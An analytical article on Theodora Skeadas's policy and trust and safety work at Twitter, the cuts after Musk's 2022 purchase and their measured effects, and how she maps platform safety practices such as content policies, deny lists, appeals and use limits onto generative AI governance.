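# Theodora Skeadas on trust and safety at Twitter and its lessons for AI

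## What did Theodora Skeadas do at Twitter?

Theodora Skeadas is a technology policy specialist who worked for about two years at Twitter, the social media company that Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. She ran or supported programmes that let people outside the company advise it, report abuse to it and study it. She lost her job in the layoffs that followed the purchase. She now heads red teaming (having people test AI systems with chosen scenarios and record the failures) at the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. She argues that AI governance grew out of the safety work of social media companies.

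That work is called trust and safety. It includes setting rules against abuse, enforcing them and designing products to reduce harm. In *The Governors' Advisors* (2022), Amre Metwally, a former YouTube policy manager, counts among its practitioners both the employees who write content policies and those who design the software that detects violations, and calls them "inside experts". Content moderation is the narrower task within it of deciding what happens to a particular post or account under the rules. A public policy team instead deals with governments and outside organisations. Katy Minshall, who headed that work for Twitter in Britain, explained in Cybersmile's *Twitter's Head of Public Policy Katy Minshall Talks Safety* (2021) that she represented the company to policymakers and helped charities and government bodies achieve their aims on the platform.

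Skeadas was on Twitter's public policy team, but in Inclusion Geeks' June 2026 podcast, *Trust, Safety, and Responsible AI with Theodora Skeadas*, she says her role "sat between public policy and trust and safety". Trust and safety staff drafted Twitter's rules and worked out how to apply them. Skeadas brought those staff the views of people outside the company whom the rules would affect. Skeadas (2023) recalls in *How the World Changed Twitter, in 25 Tweets* that much of her portfolio concerned the Middle East, North Africa and Eastern Europe.

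She already knew some of those places, having lived in Morocco during the 2011 revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt and in Turkey around the time of the 2013 Gezi Park protests. She saw people use social media both to support democratic movements and to run campaigns of hatred and disinformation. She then spent six years at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, analysing social media for the US federal government, including how the Islamic State used it to recruit.

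Skeadas's responsibility for Twitter's work varied by programme. In a 2026 article for Harvard FAS Career Services, she chooses her verbs fairly carefully to distinguish her duties, as follows.

| Skeadas's part | Work |
|---|---|
| Managed or led | Trust and Safety Council; trusted partners programme; the public policy team's research and knowledge management |
| Helped develop or coordinate | Content Governance Initiative; policies and consultations on world leaders, gender-based violence and human rights impact assessments |
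| Supported | Twitter Moderation Research Consortium; crisis response |

A short biography at the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, makes nearly the same distinction. This is weak confirmation, since speakers usually supply their own biographies. The descriptions of her role also differ slightly. On the podcast, Skeadas speaks of "helping to run" the reporting programme, while according to the Harvard article she managed it.

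### The Trust and Safety Council

The Council was a group of outside organisations that advised Twitter on its policies and products. When Twitter announced it in February 2016, it had more than 40 member organisations and experts from 13 regions. According to O'Brien and Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (2022), Patricia Cartes, the employee who set it up, wanted people around the world who could tell the company how a new policy or product might affect their communities. The members were volunteers. By the time Skeadas arrived, the Council was about five years old and had gone through one crisis.

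That crisis came in August 2019, when some members wrote to Twitter's leadership to complain that the company had stopped listening. Engadget's *Twitter's Trust and Safety advisors say the company isn't listening* (2019) reported that they had received "no advance heads-up" of policy or product changes, and that some had waited months for a reply. Nick Pickles, a Twitter policy director, told Gizmodo (2019) that the company was already discussing with members how to improve the arrangement and had heard criticism of relying on one small, centralised group.

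Twitter reorganised the Council that same year. In *Strengthening our Trust and Safety Council*, the company promised a wider membership and four permanent advisory groups. The groups covered harassment and users' safety, digital and other human rights, child sexual exploitation, and mental health and suicide prevention.

Twitter also planned temporary working groups for questions that spanned these subjects or needed other expertise, and opened them to organisations outside the Council. One worked on dehumanising language. Skeadas, who managed this structure, remembers another on content governance.

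Accounts differ on how large the Council grew. Skeadas told Inclusion Geeks that it had, "if I remember correctly, either 60 or 80" member organisations when Twitter closed it in December 2022. O'Brien and Ortutay put the number at around 100. Amnesty International (2022) wrote "almost 100", but its sentence is so close to the Associated Press's that it may not be a separate count. Anne Collier, a Council member until that month, is a better source. She wrote of "some 100" nonprofits in NetFamilyNews' *Where did my Twitter go and other end of 2022 notes* (2022). About 100 is more likely, since Skeadas was speaking from memory more than three years later. The two counts could also both be right if only one includes the temporary groups.

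Twitter's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), written evidence to a UK Parliament committee, gives the clearest account of the Council's part in making rules. Staff first researched trends in online behaviour. They then drafted public wording for the rule and wrote guidance that reviewers could apply across millions of tweets. While drafting, they asked other internal teams and the Council for comments, and for some rules they also ran a public survey. The company then trained its review teams, updated the published rules and started to enforce them. Council members therefore saw a rule before it took effect but had no part in applying it.

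Twitter also sought the Council's advice on products. According to Twitter's *Our continued collaboration with trusted partners*, the company consulted the Council early in the development of thirteen projects during 2021, Skeadas's first year or so in the job. One was Safety Mode, a setting that automatically blocked accounts for sending a user insults or repeated unwanted replies. Council members worried that it would limit counter-speech, particularly if people in positions of power, such as politicians, used it to shut out critics. Twitter responded by making each block expire after seven days. Council members' feedback on Communities, a feature in which users moderated their own groups, led Twitter to give those moderators fewer responsibilities and better tools against harassment. These examples, which Social Nation Now reprinted from Twitter's post, show advice changing real products,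 but Twitter chose them and had no reason to list the advice it rejected.

### One consultation: the rule on dehumanising language

The best-documented case is a rule that took Twitter more than three years to complete. The company already prohibited attacks on people for their race, religion and similar characteristics. It wanted to also cover language that degraded a whole group without naming a target, because scholars of political violence had argued that such language makes violence seem acceptable.

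After three months of internal work, Twitter published a draft on 25 September 2018 and, for the first time, asked all its users for comments. It had previously relied on research and on consulting the Council and other experts. The draft defined dehumanisation as "language that treats others as less than human". This covered comparing a group to animals or viruses and reducing a group to a tool for some purpose. The protected groups were very broad, and included people who shared an occupation, a political belief, a location or a social practice.

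Twitter received more than 8,000 responses from over 30 countries in two weeks. In *Twitter: Proposed dehumanisation policy fails to address concerns*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objected that the draft's wording invited overly broad interpretation. It also objected that the questionnaire left no room for detailed analysis, that it came in only eight languages, and that Twitter had explained little about how it would use the answers. Twitter had said that the draft would next go to a working group of its own policy, user research, engineering and enforcement staff.

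The rule released in July 2019 was much narrower than the draft and protected only religious groups. Twitter explained in *Updating rules against hateful conduct* that it needed to understand more before extending the rule to other groups. It recruited a global working group of outside experts for the harder categories. Cellit's repost of the announcement, *Updating our rules against hateful conduct*, includes one of the questions Twitter asked them, which was how to protect conversations within marginalised groups whose members use reclaimed slurs. A rule based only on wording would have punished those members, even though it was meant to protect them.

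Twitter then widened the rule to cover age, disability and disease in March 2020, and race, ethnicity and national origin that December, according to The Times of Israel's *Twitter bans content that 'dehumanizes' based on race, national origin*. By December 2021 the rule also covered gender, gender identity and sexual orientation, but not occupation or political belief, which had been in the 2018 draft.

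In the 2021 version of its announcement, Twitter thanked the Council, other specialist organisations and the public together for their feedback, so it is impossible to tell which changes came from the Council. Most of this history happened before Skeadas joined, and only the last extension falls within her two years. The case is therefore good evidence of how the system she managed was supposed to work, but little evidence of her own influence on it.

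### The charge of censorship

Critics attacked the Council from its first week. The Washington Times (2016) reported that it would "develop policies for censoring certain speech". In *New 'Trust and Safety Council' Is Twitter Version of 1984's Ministry of Truth*, the libertarian magazine Reason accepted that a private company could set whatever rules it liked. But it complained that almost none of the organisations on a council meant to balance safety against expression were free-speech groups, and that most worried more about too much speech than too little.

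In December 2022, after three members resigned in protest at the state of safety on the platform, Musk tweeted that it was "a crime that they refused to take action on child exploitation for years".

Sixteen former members responded on 14 December 2022, two days after Twitter dissolved the Council, in CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). They wrote that the Council "did not make decisions about specific posts or accounts" and had no say in how much Twitter invested in dealing with illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, or in how the company approached it. O'Brien and Ortutay also reported that the Council had no decision-making authority and did not review individual disputes. One of its advisory groups, which included the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, advised Twitter on child exploitation.

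This refutes the claims that Council members censored anyone or refused to act on abuse when they had the power to. It doesn't fully answer Reason's complaint, which was about influence. Metwally argues that outside experts help govern platforms by shaping what executives consider, while the executives make the decisions and take the blame, and the public seldom learns whose advice prevailed. Twitter's boast that the Council's feedback "directly informed" several products fits that description. But some advisers waited months for an answer in 2019, which shows that they weren't running the platform. The Council seems to have had real but irregular influence, with Twitter deciding how much.

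Skeadas calls the Council an example of self-governance, meaning safety rules that a company sets and enforces on itself where no law requires them. Twitter chose when to consult the Council and could close it with an email.

### Reports, data and research

The trusted partners programme handled individual cases, which the Council did not. (The name is confusing because Twitter also called Council members its "trusted partners"; Skeadas sometimes says "trusted flaggers" instead.) Journalists and human rights defenders around the world used the programme to report problems to Twitter, including impersonation, fraud, platform manipulation, human trafficking, terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Skeadas says they received "timely support", but she gives no figures for the number of reports, the speed of the replies or the share that led to action, so the programme's results are unknown.

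Similar channels give an idea of how this one worked. From 2019 Twitter ran one for the UK Parliament's security department, with a faster route for reporting abusive tweets aimed at MPs and a weekly meeting to review open incidents. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had 465 organisations from 122 countries in its Trusted Partner programme in February 2023, according to Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023). These unpaid partners report through a separate channel from ordinary users. Their cases include death threats, hacked accounts and the accounts of people in detention, which may need deactivating quickly.

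Skeadas played a supporting role in the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, which gave outside researchers data on influence operations that Twitter had traced to states and removed. Twitter had published such data since October 2018, releasing 37 datasets covering more than 200 million posts by early 2022. It disguised the identifying details of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers in these public files, in case it had included an innocent user by mistake, but consortium members received the data with the identities intact. Members had to work at a university, newsroom or nonprofit, or be enrolled on a postgraduate course. They also needed the skills to analyse large files, a public-interest project and a plan for keeping the data secure, and had to sign a data use agreement. X still describes the scheme on its website, and bars applicants who work mainly for governments or industry.

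The Consortium began as a pilot in early 2022, and that September Twitter announced that it would accept applications more widely, as Reuters' *Twitter expands research group to study content moderation* (2022) reported. Twitter had shared 15 datasets with members on 24 August 2022. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Pro-Kremlin Twitter Network Takes Aim at Ukraine and COVID-19* used one of them to describe a network built around NewsFront, a Kremlin-linked news site. The Consortium gave approved researchers more access to data, but once it existed, Twitter stopped releasing new datasets to the public.

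The research hub was a smaller project within the public policy team. Skeadas gathered studies on subjects such as disinformation, hate speech, antitrust and the open internet, and sent colleagues a monthly newsletter on new work in human rights and privacy. The hub was meant to bring research to the people who argued Twitter's case to governments.

The Content Governance Initiative, which Skeadas helped to develop, was the most ambitious of these projects and the least finished. Twitter announced it in its review of 2021 as an attempt to write down how the company should make, enforce and assess its rules, with standard guidelines for each stage and for users' appeals. The company added an advisory group to the Council to work on it. A common framework might have addressed some of ARTICLE 19's 2018 complaints about unexplained decisions. Twitter was still consulting on the guidelines at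 the time of the announcement, less than a year before Musk took over.

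## What did the cuts after the 2022 acquisition remove?

By the end of 2022 Twitter had lost its human rights team, its outside advisory council and most of its public policy staff, including Skeadas. Musk completed the $44 billion purchase in late October. *More Twitter workers were just laid off, including half the policy team* (Robison, 2022) reports that the company had 7,500 employees then and roughly 2,000 two months later.

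### Two months of cuts

The largest round of cuts came in November, when Musk laid off about half the workforce, including the human rights team. In December, a source told Robison that Twitter still had no human rights team, that much of the legal team was also gone, and that the company was barely functioning.

Skeadas kept her job in November, and the Council she managed lasted another month. On Thursday 8 December, Twitter confirmed that it would meet the members the following Monday and promised an "open conversation and Q&A" with staff, including Ella Irwin, the new head of trust and safety. The three members who resigned in protest did so that day, and people began attacking them online after Musk amplified criticism of them. On the Monday, remaining members wrote to Twitter demanding that it stop misrepresenting what the Council did, because they said the false accusations were "endangering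 current and former Council members". Later that day, shortly before the meeting was due, Twitter disbanded the Council by email. O'Brien and Ortutay reported this from images of the email that members gave them.

Soon after the purchase, Musk said he would form a "content moderation council" to help with major decisions, but he later changed his mind. Cartes, the Council's founder, complained that Musk instead polled his Twitter followers before changing moderation policies.

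Skeadas lost her job on Wednesday 21 December. Late the next day, she tweeted that half of the remaining public policy team had gone. LatestLY quoted her posts, in which she called the work "a dream job" and said she was proud of helping to protect people in conflicts in Iran, Ukraine and Libya. HRKatha also quoted her on managing the Council.

Other reports support her figure of half. Gizmodo took it from her own posts, but a Reuters source said Twitter had cut half of the 30 people left on the team, which implies 15 layoffs. CNN's Duffy, in *Twitter layoffs continue under Elon Musk*, cited a former employee who said the team had shrunk by about half, to around 15. Robison reported about 30 layoffs across the whole company, half of them in policy. Reuters, Duffy and Robison all put the policy layoffs at about 15, but their unnamed sources may overlap, so the three accounts may not be independent.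 Duffy dates the layoffs to Thursday, probably because the tweets appeared that day.

The head of the team, Sinead McSweeney, also left. McSweeney, Twitter's global vice president for public policy, had won a temporary court injunction against her dismissal and then settled with the company. Nick Pickles took over her role. One of Reuters' sources expected longer backlogs in handling requests from governments and civil rights groups, and thought that Twitter might neglect policies it was still developing. One of Robison's sources said that without its policy staff in Brussels, Twitter would struggle to comply with the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

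Skeadas's employment formally ended on 21 February 2023, two months after her "last day". The gap was probably a notice period.

### The company's reasons

Twitter told Council members that it was "reevaluating how best to bring external insights" into its work and that the Council was "not the best structure to do this". The company promised that its safety work would move "faster and more aggressively than ever before" and said it would still welcome the members' ideas.

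The point about structure had some merit, since members had complained in 2019 that the arrangement wasn't working. But Twitter proposed no other structure when it closed this one, and it cancelled the meeting where members could have discussed alternatives.

Musk gave a financial reason for the layoffs. He said that Twitter had been heading for more than $3 billion of negative cash flow in 2023, and that this was why he had "spent the last five weeks cutting costs like crazy". Robison attributes the forecast to slowing revenue, rising costs and $1.5 billion a year in payments on debt from Musk's financing of the takeover. Many advertisers had reportedly stopped spending because of his hands-off approach to content moderation, so cutting safety staff risked reducing revenue further. By the week of Skeadas's layoff, Musk thought that Twitter would roughly break even in 2023.

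A company with that forecast would have had to make cuts under any owner, and public policy staff bring in no revenue. The argument is weaker for the Council, because its members were volunteers and closing it saved little beyond the time of the employees who ran it.

### Skeadas's March 2023 essay

Three weeks after her employment ended, Skeadas published her essay on Twitter's place in the world. She began with three changes under Musk. Twitter had started charging for a feature that helped protect accounts from hacking, and it had stopped enforcing its rules on COVID misinformation. The Moderation Research Consortium had also stalled, which she thought would hurt efforts against state-backed disinformation.

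Most of the essay is a reply to a New York Times opinion column that listed 25 tweets that changed the world and invited readers to argue with the choices. Skeadas found the list "overwhelmingly US-centric". Its only tweet related to the Arab Spring was about Iran, which isn't an Arab country, and its only tweet on Hong Kong was about the cost to American basketball.

She offered 25 of her own, all from outside the United States: ten from Asia, five from Europe, four from the Middle East and North Africa, four from sub-Saharan Africa and two from Latin America. For the Arab Spring, she chose an Al Jazeera tweet about Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor who set himself on fire in December 2010. For Hong Kong, she chose the jailed democracy activist Joshua Wong.

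Many of the others come from emergencies. People in Pakistan shared the phone numbers of rescue services during the 2022 floods, and a fitness instructor in Myanmar unknowingly filmed the start of a military coup behind her aerobics class. Some show Twitter used as a weapon. Followers of Rodrigo Duterte campaigned against the journalist Maria Ressa in the Philippines, and Russia used its embassy accounts to justify invading Ukraine. A few are lighter, such as Greta Thunberg's reply to Andrew Tate about his cars.

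Twitter had dismantled teams working on human rights, elections, crisis response and information operations (organised campaigns to manipulate opinion). Skeadas warned that it "may be less prepared than it was previously to operate in a global context". She also expected people and governments to keep using it.

The list is good evidence that the stakes were global, but weak evidence for the warning. Skeadas doesn't say what the lost teams did in any of the 25 cases, and several happened before the Council existed. The May 2021 Israel–Palestine crisis even counts against the old system, because she includes it partly for "systemic deplatforming and censorship of Palestinian voices", which happened while Twitter still had all these teams. Skeadas knew the work, but her warning is a prediction that needs to be tested against later evidence.

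### Staffing and response times

The best staffing figures come from X Corp., Twitter's new parent company. In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used a legal notice to ask the company how it dealt with online hate. The regulator summarised the answers in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| Measure | Change after the October 2022 acquisition |
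|---|---|
| Public policy staff, worldwide | down 78% |
| Public policy staff, Australia | down 100% |
| Trust and safety staff, worldwide | down 30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | down 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | down 52% |
| Median response to reports about tweets | 20% slower |
| Median response to reports about direct messages | 75% slower |

These figures fit the press reports from December 2022. If the 15 or so people left in public policy were 22% of the original team, it had about 68 members before the sale. "Half the remaining team" therefore describes only the last step of a much larger cut.

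Robison's numbers also slightly support the company's case. They imply that Twitter as a whole shrank by about 73%, so trust and safety, which was cut by 30%, was one of the better protected parts of the business. Skeadas's own team and the engineers who built safety tools did not have that protection.

X Corp. told the regulator that it had not formally engaged with any First Nations organisations from the time it lost its last Australian policy and safety staff until May 2023, although it had dealt with many in earlier years. This bears directly on the kind of work Skeadas did. The loss of staff and the loss of outside advice are closely connected, since nobody was left in the country to keep up the contact.

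The slower responses are harder to interpret. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said only that they "coincided with" the staff cuts. Over roughly the same months, X reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct. It put none of them under extra scrutiny. More abusive users could have meant more reports to answer. Moderators were also mainly responsible for answering user reports, so the delay is poor evidence of the effect of losing the policy team.

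The staffing numbers are fairly credible because X Corp. had little reason to exaggerate its own cuts. But the regulator found several of X Corp.'s first answers incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant, and the company had to supply more information after the deadline.

### Hate speech on the platform

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, examined 4.7 million English-language posts from the start of 2022 to 9 June 2023 (The New Daily, 2025). The rate of hate speech was about 50% higher for several months after the purchase than in the months before it, according to the journal's press release, which the science news service Scimex carried as *After Elon Musk took over, hate speech increased on X (Twitter)* (2025). The increase covered racist, homophobic and transphobic slurs. Hickey and colleagues also found that activity by inauthentic accounts, such as those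 used for spam and disinformation, did not fall and may have risen.

This is hard to reconcile with Twitter's promise of faster and more aggressive safety work. The findings don't support X's public claim that users' exposure to hate speech fell after the purchase. But exposure is different from posting, since a platform could in principle carry more hateful posts and show each of them to fewer people.

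The study can't isolate the effect of the cuts, because Musk changed the staff, the rules and the set of banned accounts at nearly the same time. Earlier research had found that hate speech rose immediately after he took over, weeks before Twitter closed the Council and halved the policy team. Those two decisions therefore can't have started the rise, though they might have helped prolong it.

Skeadas's warning covered elections, conflicts and state propaganda around the world, much of it in languages other than English. A study of slurs in English tests only a small part of that warning.

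### Researchers' access to data

The most relevant evidence on transparency is the EU's fine against X, announced on 5 December 2025, the first under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission gave three grounds in *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025): X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users about who had been verified, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it failed to give researchers access to public data. The third accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026).

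The European Commission didn't publish its full decision on X, but a US congressional committee did. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the findings on researchers' access to data. From August to November 2023, researchers could either pay up to $5,000 for commercial access or write to an email address that X hadn't publicised, and X approved none of the emailed requests. It then launched an application form but approved nobody before 26 January 2024. By May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications, some of them only because the applicant was based outside the EU. Successful applicants could collect a million tweets a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had allowed.

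That last comparison is the clearest sign of decline. The fine was for breaking legal duties that didn't yet apply when Skeadas worked there, so it doesn't measure a decline. It also doesn't concern the research consortium's data on removed accounts, because the Digital Services Act covers posts that are still public.

The cuts may not be the main cause either. X was willing to sell the data, so the barrier was largely a pricing decision. The slow and mistaken handling of applications does look like what Robison's source predicted when Twitter lost its Brussels experts, but the connection is a guess. The Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content and information manipulation when it issued the fine, so the decision doesn't settle whether X had become worse at handling them.

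In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act and gave it six months to provide free access, screen applications faster and change its terms of service so that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The EU's advisory board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient overall. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them.

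X is also contesting the fine at the EU's General Court. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department accused the Commission of regulatory overreach and said it had applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission says it has plenty of evidence and will defend its decision.

The evidence confirms that Twitter lost most of the staff who dealt with outside groups, and that researchers got much less data from the company afterwards. There is also good evidence that hate speech in English increased, but much less evidence for Skeadas's main worry, that Twitter would handle crises and elections abroad worse than before.

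### Skeadas on the wider industry

By 2026 Skeadas saw Twitter as an early case of a wider cutback in trust and safety. She told Inclusion Geeks that trust and safety teams grew after the 2016 US presidential campaign, when election misinformation became a public concern, and again during the pandemic because of false health claims. She said they have declined "in some ways" since late 2022, when many companies downsized them. Some teams are "still going strong", she added, and new regulation may make up for part of the loss, although it takes time.

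Skeadas gave no staffing numbers for other companies. As board co-chair of the Integrity Institute, which represents trust and safety workers, she is well placed to notice such a trend, but the role also gives her a stake in how people see it.

Her newest example was Meta, which she said had recently announced a move away from contracts with outsourcing companies. These companies employ many of the people who review posts and label data for AI systems. She called Meta the world's largest buyer of such contracts and said companies in Kenya, Nigeria, India and the Philippines hold a disproportionate share of them. She said the outsourcing company Sama had announced more than 1,000 layoffs in Nairobi a few days before the interview, after losing a contract with Meta.

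Skeadas cited no source for these claims, so the number of layoffs and the reason for them need confirmation. She also grouped moderators with data labellers, so it is unclear how many of the Nairobi jobs involved moderation.

If Skeadas is right, Meta's cuts differ from the one that ended her job at Twitter. Twitter dismissed the employees who consulted outsiders about its rules, whereas Meta is cutting some of the people who apply rules to individual posts. She sees Meta's cuts as a deliberate move away from human involvement in the process. She also stressed that contract workers have little or no recourse when the work ends and that many get no help finding other work.

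## Which platform safety practices does Skeadas apply to generative AI?

Skeadas applies four practices from social media to generative AI: written content policies, lists of blocked terms, automated enforcement with a right of appeal, and limits on what people may use a product for. She described them in the 2026 interview with Inclusion Geeks, where she called the move from trust and safety to AI governance "just a sequential one".

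Skeadas starts with self-governance at social media companies, where trust and safety teams chose the guardrails, such as age checks or prompts that nudge users towards safer behaviour. AI companies then hired many of the same people, who brought their principles with them. For Skeadas, AI governance means working out the best practices and safety mechanisms for every stage of developing, releasing and adopting an AI system.

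Skeadas named OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, as companies that draw heavily on former staff of Meta, Twitter and Google, though she gave no figures. For example, Dave Willner helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later became head of trust and safety at OpenAI, according to the introduction to his talk *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that most came from trust and safety or cybersecurity. Skeadas herself writes trust and safety policies full-time for the delivery company DoorDash and runs red teaming part-time, as she explains in Harvard career services' *My own journey into this space* (2026).

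People can change employers without passing on what they learned, though. In Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, a former TikTok safety worker complains that the trust and safety and AI safety communities often hold parallel conversations and don't share their lessons.

### Content policies and deny lists

A platform's content policy describes what users may not post. Skeadas's example is a ban on crisis misinformation, meaning false claims during a war or health emergency that could sway public opinion in a harmful way. The platform removes posts that break the rule and may remove accounts that repeatedly break it.

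With a language model, the company has to apply its policy before there is any content to remove, so it trains the model to refuse some requests and to answer others in a particular way. Skeadas describes this as bringing the model closer to "user preferences or company preferences". The two can conflict, and she doesn't say which should take priority.

Both kinds of company also have to write rules for people with very different customs. In the Gender Security Project's *Feminist Tech Geopolitics with Theodora Skeadas*, she retells a story from Sri Lanka about a photo of a young couple holding hands in a park. Someone took and shared the photo without their consent, which damaged their reputations. Social media companies refused to remove it because they saw nothing sexual in it.

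A model could in principle do better, because it can answer each person differently. Skeadas told Inclusion Geeks about a Navajo woman whose community puts away photos of a dead relative and avoids speaking of the person. Skeadas's own Greek American family does the opposite. A model could answer in keeping with either custom if users disclosed their background, but Skeadas sees powerful arguments for and against having them do so.

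A deny list is a much cruder tool that blocks any post on a platform containing a listed term. In a generative AI system, it can block a request that contains the term or stop the model from producing it. Exact matching is easy to evade, since users can misspell a slur or ask for a religious insult without using any listed word. Skeadas suggests training models to recognise related meanings, so that they also catch what she calls a "sister term or a cousin term".

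Blocking related meanings closes this gap, but it could also block a historian's question or a victim's account of abuse. Twitter had already struggled with reclaimed slurs when it wrote its rule on dehumanising language. The more broadly a company blocks content, the more it needs a way to correct its mistakes.

### Automated enforcement and appeals

Platforms handle too many posts for people to check them all, so algorithms look for violations and often act on them automatically. Skeadas says this makes a good appeals system important, because users need a way to get wrongly removed posts and accounts restored.

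She applies the same idea to companies that use AI to make decisions about people. Her example is a tool that assesses whether an image is genuine when a user appeals against a fraud decision. She wants staff to compare the tool's assessments with human ones every week, or at least every month. If it wrongly flags too many honest users, the company should retrain it or stop using it. She also wants a person to review any recommendation to penalise a user, such as by closing an account, before the company acts on it.

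These checks are practical, but the comparison assumes that the human reviewer is right. Skeadas says the human is only "theoretically" perfect. If reviewers and the tool share a bias, their results will match, so the comparison won't reveal it. She therefore recommends testing separately for bias, such as a hiring tool's preference for graduates of elite universities.

It's harder to appeal when a chatbot refuses a request. Gillespie and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's feedback menu lets users complain that the model "Refused when it shouldn't have", but that it isn't clear how these complaints reach the designers. A complaint may improve a later model, but the user gets no ruling on the refusal. But the user can rephrase the question, an easier remedy than any available to someone who has lost a social media account.

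### Limits on use and the EU AI Act

The fourth practice restricts what people can use a system for, regardless of what they type into it. As a legal example, Skeadas cites the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sorts uses by how much harm they could do.

| Tier | Examples | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime | Ban |
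| High risk | Screening job applicants; marking exams; assessing credit | Risk management, records and human oversight |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No special duties |

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

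Skeadas strongly supports the ban on social scoring. She describes a social score as a number meant to capture a person's whole value to society, based on things like education, job, friends and other people's opinions. She objects that such scores rest on flawed data. Even ordinary ratings, she says, give too much weight to bad experiences because unhappy customers are more likely to leave reviews.

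The ban is narrower than her summary suggests. It covers only scores that rate people over time on their behaviour or personal traits and lead to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what the person did. Hosts could normally use a guest's Airbnb rating to decide on bookings, but a landlord or employer who used it to reject someone could be breaking the law.

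### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Skeadas also cites a limit that a company set itself. Anthropic's contract terms barred the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk five days later, and that the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

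Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought Anthropic could deny the military a function it relied on, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version.

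The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deliberate sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

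Skeadas mentioned the dispute only briefly, saying that the government "wasn't interested in that kind of red line". But it exposes a weakness in her fourth practice. Twitter could enforce its rules on ordinary users because they needed Twitter more than it needed any one of them, but Anthropic's customer could punish it. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic kept its limits, but other suppliers may decide they can't afford to. The AI Act wouldn't settle a dispute like this in Europe, because it exempts military uses.

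### Sora and Claude Mythos

Skeadas gave two more examples of companies holding back their own products. The first was Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which she said people had used widely to make footage of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. She believed OpenAI withdrew it partly for this reason.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was withdrawing Sora and closed the app on 26 April, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, so Skeadas was right that Sora was still available in some contexts when she spoke.

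The evidence for her explanation is much weaker. OpenAI's statement to Engadget, in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), cited its focus and growing demand for computing power, but didn't mention misuse. New downloads had also fallen by 32% between November and December. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power while OpenAI was prioritising business products. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported a plan to bring Sora back, which would be odd if fake war footage had been the main problem.

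AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes a growing number of experts and campaigners worried about realistic deepfakes and nonconsensual images. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., but only after protests from their families and an actors' union. That restriction is a better example of a guardrail than Sora's closure. Social media companies, too, often acted only after a public outcry.

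Her second example was a new Anthropic model that she said "could break into any system". She didn't name it, but the description fits Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted this model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, releasing it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Skeadas overstated its power. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

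By the time the podcast came out, Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public. In its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company said that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. It kept the division between Fable and Mythos in November, when it released one underlying model under both names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

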